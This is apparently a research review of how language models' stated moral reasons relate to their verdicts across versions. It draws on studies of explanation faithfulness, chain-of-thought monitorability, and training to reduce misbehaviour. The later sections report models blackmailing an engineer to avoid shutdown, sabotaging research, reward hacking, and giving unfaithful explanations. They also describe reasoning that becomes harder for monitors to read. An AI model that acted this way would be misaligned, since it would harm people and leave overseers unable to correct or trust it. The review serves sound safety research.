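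The test also supplies the considerations, so a model only has to recognise and rank them. Its ranking could differ from the reasons it would give in its own words. Because the test is well known, a model may also have seen the items and their scoring in its training data.

*Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (Naser, 2026), published in *Technology in Society*, is a larger study of successive releases. According to Kaplan, it traces changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan does not say whether Naser inferred those values from verdicts or from stated reasons. If they came from verdicts, the study would show that moral answers drift between releases, but not whether explanations do. In either case, evidence of an early signal would require measuring both verdicts and stated reasons on the same cases.

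*The Moving Target* found that answers themselves can also change a lot between releases of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. The audit covered 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions, and the drift stayed well above the no-drift baseline when the researchers scored answers more strictly or left out any one benchmark or model family. They calculated that baseline by assuming independent results, rather than measuring it by repeatedly running an unchanged model.

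The audit recorded scores but not reasons, so it is only context here. But it suggests a practical problem. If many answers change between generations, fewer cases have matching verdicts, and those may be the easy ones. On easy cases, a new version may give the same stock explanation as its predecessor even if its reasons on harder cases have changed.

### What can look like a reason shift

The most obvious alternative explanation is a change in the prompt or the form of the answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models gave the same verdict under two structured prompts in only about two thirds of cases. When they also gave the models the story alone, with no instructions, all three of a model's verdicts matched in just 35.7% of cases.

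Removing a sentence from the story or altering a trivial detail flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share as repeated runs of the unchanged story. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. An evaluator who rewrites old cases, perhaps because the originals have leaked into training data, can therefore change small details fairly safely but should keep the point of view.

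These figures describe verdicts, but reasons are probably at least as sensitive, since Samway and colleagues found that merely asking for the verdict first made models' reasons more consequentialist. If a provider changes its default system prompt when it releases a new model, the change users see in the reasons will be real but may have nothing to do with retraining.

Even with identical prompts, two versions can respond differently to the answer format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measured several of these effects on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed second, but almost no preference for either verdict after the study balanced out the words and positions. Sonnet 5 still preferred the affirmative verdict, by up to 0.32. A yes-or-no test could therefore count two versions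 as agreeing or disagreeing on a case because of the form of the question, which would put the wrong cases into the comparison of reasons. A fairly simple remedy from the study is to have the model state its decision in free text and a separate model record it. When models from two different families did the recording, they agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both had scored.

Models often appeal to several frameworks within one answer, which can also cause false alarms. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, gave 1,200 moral cases to GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and had them reason in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, a judge model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, and the theory with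 the most points counted as dominant.

The dominant moral theory changed between consecutive reasoning steps 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same theory throughout. This is more consistent than picking one of five theories at random at each step, which would produce a change 80% of the time and a consistent answer less than 1% of the time. But the label for an answer still depends heavily on which part of it the coder considers. GPT-5's reasoning was on average mainly deontological at the first, second and fourth steps and mainly utilitarian at the third. If a new version wrote more about the different perspectives and less about its final judgment, a coder could classify more of its answers as utilitarian, even if the new version gave consequences no more weight than before.

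The dominant theory also seldom had a majority. At a single step it most often received around 35 points out of 100, where an even split would give each theory 20. If another theory received 30, a shift of a few points would change which theory was dominant. Comparing the full distribution of points over the whole answer is therefore safer than recording only the dominant theory.

That distribution depends on the accuracy of the judge. Huang and colleagues compared its scores with those of three trained people and found an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means that two sets of scores have the same proportions. But if a person gave the five theories 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, a judge that always gave each theory 20 would reach a similarity of 0.82. The check suggests that the judge is roughly right about the mix of theories, but provides little assurance that the judge can detect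 a small shift.

Telling a model which moral theory to use can change its verdicts, so this instruction cannot be used to hold verdicts steady while studying the reasons. Huang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 100 cases. When the models reasoned in steps and could use any theory, they gave the benchmark's answer 60.8% of the time. When they were told to use one particular theory, they did so 53.4% of the time, averaged over all five theories.

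Finally, a version may change while its name stays the same. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. If an evaluator measured the old version's noise floor in January and collected the new version's answers in March, an unannounced update to either could distort the result. Two runs on either side of such an update would make the noise floor too high and could hide a real shift. The evaluator can reduce this risk by alternating between the two versions over a few days and repeating the old version's run at the end. This is impossible once the provider has withdrawn the old version, so it helps to save several runs of each version while it is still available.

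Providers can also change a model's settings without notice. In Madur's results, switching on light reasoning changed the framework label in up to 19% of scenarios. A provider that altered the default amount of reasoning could cause a similar change without retraining the model.

### Stricter or more lenient verdicts with the same priorities

A model's verdicts can also change while its priorities stay nearly the same. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, found this when they varied the language in which models read and reasoned about moral conflicts. Nine models judged whether the narrator was in the wrong in 847 stories from a Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. They judged the stories under all four combinations of story language and reasoning language, using English and Chinese.

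On the Reddit stories, changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of "in the wrong" verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. In one example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model judged against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese.

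To find out whether the priorities had changed, Li and colleagues used the verdicts to estimate the weight of each moral consideration. Five language models scored how prominent seven considerations were in every story: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, purity, family authority, and social authority. Li and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as in the previous section.

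The constant, which reflects a model's general severity, changed with the language, but the order of the weights mostly stayed the same. The average rank correlation between language conditions was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order, and none was below 0.82. Ernie-4.5 is the clearest example. Its share of "in the wrong" verdicts changed by more than 20 points depending on the language it reasoned in, but the pattern of its weights stayed similar. Li and colleagues describe such changes as calibration drift rather than value drift. They consider this easier to correct, because a developer would only have to adjust the model's general severity.

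The priorities were not perfectly stable, however. If three pairs of neighbours among the seven considerations swapped places, the rank correlation would still be 0.89. Li and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is noise. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as in English, so some of the leniency may come from shorter deliberation instead of the language.

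Like Madur's experiment, this is a comparison within one model, but an update could have the same effect, as with the "more lenient" version in the previous section. A falling probability of "wrong" across many kinds of case could warn of the verdict flips that follow, but tracking the priorities would not.

This study estimates the models' priorities as weights from their verdicts, and the models' explanations were not always as stable as those weights. Li and colleagues read individual explanations and found that a model reasoning in a different language could apply a different moral framework to the same facts. In their example, the English reasoning stresses equality and the Chinese reasoning stresses loyalty. An evaluator who tracked only explanations might conclude that the model's values had changed, while one who tracked only the weights would conclude that it had mainly become more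 lenient.

Li and colleagues also checked whether verdicts changed less often when the explanations were more similar. When the story stayed in the same language, changing the language of the reasoning flipped 19.3% of verdicts overall, but only 2.9% in the quarter of comparisons with the most similar explanations. Similar reasoning usually came with the same verdict, but comparing the stated reasons would probably have missed the change in that 2.9%.

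## Do the stated reasons drive the verdicts?

Models' explanations only partly match what drives their answers, and how well they match varies with the model, the subject and the training. Researchers test this by changing one feature of a question at a time and checking whether the features that change the answer also appear in the explanation. Most of these experiments concern social stereotypes, medicine or consumer choices, so they are indirect evidence about moral verdicts. They still complicate comparisons between versions, because training can greatly change how accurate a model's explanations are while hardly changing its choices. A shift in stated reasons may therefore reflect new values, or only a change in how accurately the explanations reflect the old ones.

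### Two ways to be unfaithful

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. If a model condemns an act because it involved theft, but says the reason was that it involved lying, the explanation is both incomplete and unsound.

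In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, character and age, but never gender. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and one explanation praised her greater experience. Gender clearly influenced the choice, so the explanations were incomplete.

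### Measuring faithfulness step by step

Matton and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general method:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, genders and skills, and suggests other values for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed, and everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers the original and every edited question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
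4. The researchers calculate how much each edit changes the distribution of answers. This is the concept's effect.
5. The second model reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as a reason. This is the concept's citation rate, which is an average over the original and edited questions.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and citation rates. It is 1 if citation rates rise exactly in line with effects, and negative if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter least.

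For one edit, the effect is

effect = Σ_y P_edited(y) × ln(P_edited(y) / P_original(y))

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. If a concept has several edits, its effect is their average. Fifty answers give a rough estimate, so Matton and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the questions together, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

They tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the faithfulness scores with their 90% credible intervals.

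| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

All the scores are positive, so the explanations were at least partly connected to the verdicts. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models confidently, and all three models are now old.

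One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When wealth was removed from the question, GPT-4o often named the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgments that could be stereotypes. GPT-4o gave the question's ambiguity as its reason, but the mention of wealth also influenced its answer.

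A model can score well despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 almost never cited wealth either, although wealth had a substantial effect on its answers (0.28). It still scored 0.72 on the same question because the tasks, which it always cited, had a slightly larger effect.

### The procedure on a moral case

Suppose a model judges this case. Mara has promised to drive her neighbour to the hospital on Tuesday. She cancels to go to a concert but tells him she is ill, and he misses his appointment. The model calls this wrong with probability 0.80. The table shows invented results for four edits to the case.

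| Feature | Edited version | P(wrong) | Effect | Cited in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Mara had only said she might drive him | 0.50 | 0.223 | 30% of explanations |
| Missed appointment | Someone else drives him there in time | 0.60 | 0.105 | 90% |
| Lie | Mara tells him about the concert | 0.75 | 0.007 | 60% |
| Day of the week | It happens on a Thursday | 0.80 | 0.000 | 0% |

For the promise, the effect is 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.80) + 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.20) = 0.223. The promise affects the verdict most, but the explanations mostly cite the missed appointment, and they cite the lie twice as often as the promise. The faithfulness score is 0.12.

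If we leave out the day of the week, the score falls to −0.55. Including an irrelevant detail that neither affects the model's verdict nor appears in its explanation makes the explanations look more faithful. The scores of two versions are therefore comparable only if the evaluator uses the same list of features for both.

A reason's effect is also harder to measure when an act is wrong for several reasons at once. In the earlier example with weights of 4.2 for both harm and a broken promise, removing the promise from a case with both features lowers the probability of "wrong" from 0.998 to 0.90, an effect of 0.32. Removing it from the promise-only case lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.12, an effect of 1.68, even though the promise has the same weight in both cases. An evaluator who recorded only majority verdicts would see no change after removing either feature from the first case,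 and might wrongly conclude that neither stated reason influenced the verdict. Comparing log-odds avoids this problem because removing the promise lowers them by 4.2 in both cases.

Features that usually occur together are harder to edit separately. A cruel lie, for instance, is hard to make honest without also making it less cruel. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on such correlated concepts and suggest editing several at once.

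### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues developed a way to make explanations more complete without retraining the model. A second model finds every concept in the question that the explanation does not cite and deletes it. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new conversation, so the deleted concepts can no longer influence its answer. The method therefore changes the answer to fit the explanation.

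The same procedure can serve as a quick test. If an explanation of Mara's case cites the appointment and the lie but not the promise, the evaluator deletes the promise and the day of the week and asks again. The probability of "wrong" falls from 0.80 to 0.50, so the explanation was incomplete. The test cannot detect an unsound explanation, because it keeps every fact the explanation cites. Luo and colleagues point out that it can also mislead if deleting one fact changes the meaning of another.

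In their first experiment, they added a hint to factual questions, such as a remark that the user liked one of the answers. When the hint had changed a model's answer, the explanation cited it only about 23% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B, after correcting for chance. On these questions, the removal method raised the correlation between effects and citation rates from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

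The method helped less on 100 questions about social bias, where the influences were not planted. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma, from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B, and hardly at all for Qwen3.5-9B, but the intervals overlapped. Qwen3.5-9B cited different concepts in each answer, so the method deleted different ones on each run. The starting scores, 0.62 to 0.78, are not much higher than those Matton and colleagues found for older models, although the two studies calculated them somewhat differently.

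Luo and colleagues also tested whether an explanation helps another model predict how the first model will answer a related question. This is close to what an early warning requires. The measure compares the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gain is 0.20. The gains on the hint questions were −0.08 and −0.19, so the explanations made the predictions worse, although the first figure could be chance. Those questions are a worst case, because Luo and colleagues picked ones where the hint had changed the answer. But the gains on the social bias questions were also small, from 0.01 to 0.10. Someone who already knew a model's answer would have learned little more about its next answer from reading the explanation.

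### Testing the tests

A faithfulness score is useful only if it is higher for faithful explanations than for unfaithful ones. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested seven measures on pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. They created these pairs by altering the facts available to a model, mostly by putting a false statement in its prompt. For example, one copy is altered to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that mentions research is faithful only for the first copy. For that copy, a good measure should score this explanation higher than one that mentions law.

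Random guessing would identify the right explanation half the time. None of the seven measures beat this on all four tasks with both of the main models. The most reliable measure, which rewords the model's visible reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Another identified the right explanation 94% of the time on an analogy task with Gemma, but 32% of the time with Qwen. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no measure was significantly better than chance.

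Some of the failures have simple causes. Yes-or-no measures scored close to zero because most pairs were tied, and a tie counted as a failure. On the fact-checking task, one measure rose from 0.01 to 0.82 when it used changes in probability instead. On the analogy task, the alterations to the models may not have worked properly, so the explanation assumed to be faithful may not have been.

Zaman and Srivastava's results are a good reason not to rely on a faithfulness score until it has passed a check like theirs, although they did not test the method of Matton and colleagues and none of their tasks was moral. Their pairs of models resemble two versions that agree on a verdict for different reasons. An evaluator could make moral pairs in the same way, by training one copy of a model to condemn lies mainly for the harm they do and another to condemn them mainly as breaches of trust. The evaluator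 could then check whether the score matches each explanation to the right copy.

### Asking a model for its weights

The studies described so far measure whether models mention what influenced them without being specifically asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked directly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and trained the models on 50 choices that followed them. The training examples never stated the weights.

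The researchers then estimated the weights from each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. Reported and estimated weights correlated at r = 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the models without the training were almost unrelated to these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense cannot explain the result.

Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models used the preferences they already had.

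| Preferences | Model | Before training to report | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Trained in | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already present | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Already present | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.46 means the reported weights account for about a fifth of the variation in the estimated ones, and at 0.71 they account for about half. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

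This is the best evidence that models can report the weights behind their choices as well as produce plausible reasons. But choosing a flat for Macbeth doesn't involve a moral conviction. If Kasat and colleagues are right that training rewards principled language, then training encourages models to misreport their moral reasons more than their preferences about flats. Plunkett and colleagues also did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning the preferences might separately have taught the models to give matching descriptions.

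The last two rows of the table matter for comparing versions. The second round of training taught the models to report weights. Plunkett and colleagues treat the models' existing preferences as unchanged by this training, but anyone who compared only the reports from before and after it would have seen the models' stated priorities change.

### What accurate self-reports look like inside a model

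In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) followed a similar change through training. They trained Qwen3 models on choices for fictional characters, but not on reports. Their main comparison used two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model, saved at steps 1,000 and 3,000.

| Correlation | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Between the model's choices and the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
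| Between the model's choices and its own reports | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose correctly long before it could explain its choices. Between the two copies, its choices improved moderately, while its reports of how it chose went from nearly useless to fairly accurate. If the copies had been two product releases, comparing their stated reasons would have suggested a large change in priorities.

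Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports of the new preferences ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Whether a model reasoned before answering also mattered. When the 32-billion-parameter model did so, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though Atkinson and colleagues ran this check only once. A version comparison should therefore test faithfulness in the setting that people use.

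Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the models for a sign of accurate reporting. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, one of each pair on the early copy and the other on the late copy, and estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49. The similarity between the choosing and reporting patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate group and 0.08 in the inaccurate group.

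This suggests that a model reports its preferences accurately when it uses the same internal information to choose and to report. In principle, a developer could check for this without reading the reports. But the two groups overlapped, so the method cannot classify a single model reliably. It also needs access to the model's parameters, and the preferences tested were simple weighted sums of five attributes.

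### Visible reasoning in current models

According to Luo and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that social stereotypes could influence a model's answer without appearing in its visible reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length often used hints in the prompt without acknowledging them.

Much of the later research studies monitorability, which is how well someone who reads the reasoning can predict or detect a particular aspect of the model's behaviour. This is a weaker standard than faithfulness, because the reasoning can reveal one influence and omit others. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes an existing test that involves morality. The prompt contains a suggestion that pushes the model towards a wrong moral judgment, and a monitor looks for that influence in the reasoning without seeing the final answer. An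 evaluator could run this test on two versions of a model to see whether the newer one's reasoning reveals less about such pressure.

An earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. More recent evidence points to a decline. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied monitorability at OpenAI using two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architectural changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could improve the second. The researchers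 call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that the hardest mathematics problems earlier models could solve without written working would take a strong student about six minutes, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

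This probably matters more for moral verdicts than the mathematical example suggests. A model may still need to write down its steps to do a difficult calculation, but it can give a moral verdict on a short case without writing any reasoning, as many of the experiments in earlier sections required. So when a model does write out its reasoning, that reasoning may contribute little to the verdict.

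Monitorability has also changed between successive versions. The commentary *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's test report for Astra, which describes a decrease relative to earlier models. Training can raise or lower monitorability. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies one cause of decline, a training reward that does not match what the developer wants. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and had some benefits in ordinary models too.

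### New values or new reporting

A simple formula shows why a change in faithfulness can look like a change in values. Suppose that a fraction f of a model's explanations reflect its operative reasons, and the rest are stock explanations learned from text. Then

stated share = f × operative share + (1 − f) × stock share

In the running example, promise-keeping fell from 50% to 41% of the reasons a model gave. If promise-keeping makes up 30% of the reasons in stock explanations, two changes could have caused the fall.

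| | Old version | Promises count less | Reporting gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative share of promise-keeping | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Faithful fraction f | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Stated share of promise-keeping | 50% | 41% | 41% |

The new version's explanations look the same in both cases, but only the loss of weight brings the model closer to excusing broken promises. A change in reporting can also conceal a change in values. If f were 0.50 in the old version, promise-keeping would make up 40% of its stated reasons. If the new version were fully faithful but promise-keeping's operative share had fallen to 40%, the stated share would still be 40%, and the evaluator would miss the change.

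An evaluator can separate the two by running the faithfulness test on both versions with the same edited cases, feature list and judge. This shows whether the effects, the citation rates or both have changed.

| Effects on the verdict | Stated reasons | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed in the same direction | The model's priorities have changed and its explanations reflect this |
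| Unchanged | Changed | The model reports or words its reasons differently |
| Changed | Unchanged | The priorities have changed and the explanations miss it |
| Changed | Changed in the opposite direction | Both have changed, and the explanations mislead |

Suppose a new version of the model that judged Mara responds to the four edits exactly as the old version did, but gives different reasons for its verdicts. It cites the promise in 90% of its explanations, up from 30%, the missed appointment in 60%, down from 90%, and the lie in 20%, down from 60%. Someone who read only the explanations would wrongly conclude that the model now cares more about promises and less about harm. The promise already mattered most in the old version. The faithfulness score rises from 0.12 to 0.97 only because the new explanations describe the verdicts more accurately.

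The score alone would not support this conclusion, because it can stay the same while a model stops omitting one influence and starts omitting another. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the effect and citation rate of each feature, again using log-odds for the effects.

Faithfulness is hard to measure precisely with few questions. With 30 questions, Matton and colleagues report intervals about 0.6 wide for social bias, so a change from 0.7 to 0.5 could easily go unnoticed. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, an interval 0.2 wide would require roughly 250 to 300 questions, and detecting a difference between two versions would require more. Faithfulness scores also have a noise floor, which the evaluator should measure.

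An evaluator who has estimated how edits to a set of cases affect both versions' verdicts already knows whether the priorities have changed in those cases. The explanations are useful for the cases that nobody has edited. The evaluator can test a random sample of cases, and if the explanations are about equally faithful in both versions, a shift in reasons in the remaining cases should be taken seriously. If faithfulness has changed, the evaluator should edit the remaining cases too before treating the shift as a warning.

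## Does changing a model's reasons change its behaviour in new cases?

Training experiments show that the reasons attached to a behaviour can greatly change what a model does in new situations, though not always in the direction the reasons suggest. A model can also adopt a new view in conversation without behaving as one would expect from that view. This matters for comparing versions because a change in a model's stated reasons, even one that accurately reflects how the model decides, is a useful warning only if it affects what the model does outside the test set.

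A direct test would train two copies of a model to give the same verdicts for different reasons. One copy would learn to condemn broken promises because promises are binding, and the other because people get hurt. The experimenter would then ask both about a broken promise that hurts nobody. Existing experiments come close to this design, but most study harmful actions instead of moral verdicts. They also differ in where the reasons appear, such as in the model's own explanation, in the instructions it receives during training, or in documents it learns from beforehand.

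### Training the explanation as well as the refusal

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Its main measure was how often the model misbehaved in three test scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

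Researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate of unethical choices only to 15%.

Next, they generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to oppose deception, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They again kept only refusals, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses discussed the model's ethical obligations at greater length. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

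This is the closest of their comparisons to the direct experiment. The assistant refused in both sets of training transcripts, but training on refusals with fuller moral explanations removed about 86% of the misbehaviour, compared with about a third for plainer refusals. The models were trained and tested without a separate reasoning stage, so "reasoning" here means the explanation a user would see. Training on stated reasons therefore changed what the model did, which is evidence that such reasons are more than decoration.

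The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons. A response written under the added instruction might also document the problem or raise it with a manager, so the model may have learned better alternatives as well as better reasons. The plainer refusals also contained some moral reasoning. In one, an assistant that inspects fishing boats declined to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity. The 3% also comes from the best of several instructions, and picking the best result tends to exaggerate an effect.

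### What carried over to other tests

The test scenarios resembled the training dilemmas, so Kutasov and colleagues also tried very different data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant suggests ways to respond faster but leaves it to the people responsible for the grid to set that limit, and explains why.

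| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Test | Misbehaviour before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | Three scenarios | 22% | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller moral explanations | 30 million | Three scenarios | 22% | about 3% |
| More refusals of the same kind | 85 million | Three scenarios | 22% | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | Three scenarios | 22% | about 1% |
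| Documents about the constitution, with some stories | over 300 million | Blackmail only | over 60% | 25% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of refusals with about 1/28 as much text, even though the assistant in these conversations never faced the temptation itself. This result depended on Claude rewriting each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the rate fell only to 19%. The rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reasons less well than the one between the two sets of refusals.

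Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Two models could therefore score about 1% on the same dilemmas and still behave differently elsewhere. The reasons in the training data may not explain all of this difference, because the data also covered different situations, and Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied training generalises better.

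The documents about the constitution resembled ordinary internet text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. The fictional stories about admirable AIs narrated a character's decisions and the reasons for them, and most had nothing to do with blackmail. The best mixture of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, both in questions about the constitution and in a lighter version of the audit.

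This is weaker evidence about reasons, because no comparison set showed the same good behaviour without explaining it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. They also found that their models described "Claude's" beliefs differently from their own, and that this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore be able to state the reasons it has learned without fully adopting them.

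### The same conduct under different instructions

Other experiments train models on the same conduct but change the instructions that come with it. They build on *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which found that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user can also make it harmful or deceptive in unrelated conversations. Training on the same kind of insecure code did not have this broad effect when the request said the code was for teaching.

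Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested such models again in *Inoculation Prompting*. The models trained with the teaching request still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, so they had learned the narrow behaviour, but it spread less to their other answers. However, when Tan and colleagues told these models that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class, a small fraction of their answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. The original model did not do this under the same instruction. The teaching context had apparently confined the bad behaviour to similar contexts, so an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

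MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, for instance by making a program exit before anyone can test it. Models that learned to do this also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions described the exploits as acceptable, the models still learned them but did not become broadly misaligned.

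Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this result with Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. When an instruction approved of the cheating, the model ended up about as well behaved as versions that had never learned to cheat. In another replication, however, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested.

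One of Tan and colleagues' results is evidence against the explanation that the models learned a good reason for the conduct and generalised from it. They trained models on insecure code with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious and evil. Training with this instruction also prevented most of the broader misbehaviour after they removed it. If the models had been adopting the stated reason, the instruction should have made them worse.

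Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model less when the instruction already makes the behaviour unsurprising. They found the same pattern in a harmless example. Models trained on Spanish answers in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish, later answered in English but often still used capitals. The instruction's content matters, because a similar instruction that didn't mention flawed code had no protective effect. But the instruction may work by explaining the training example rather than by giving the model a principle to act on.

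These experiments are only loosely analogous to a shift in a model's reasons, because the reason comes from the user or the developer and the model does not have to repeat or endorse it. An evaluator comparing two versions sees the justifications they write, which might not mention the context that shaped their training. The experiments do show that training on the same conduct can lead to very different behaviour in other situations, depending on how the training presents that conduct.

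### When a model accepts a new reason but doesn't follow it

Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model that had already accepted a reason would generalise from it. Before training Llama on coding problems, they trained it on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. By most tests of what a model says, Llama then accepted this reason. It described reward hacking more favourably, defended this view in debates and approved more of cheating solutions.

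After the same training on coding problems, this model became more misaligned than the model that had never read the documents. On a combined score, where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without the documents ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, although they described cheating as good, strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. Someone who had read only the model's explanations would have expected the opposite result.

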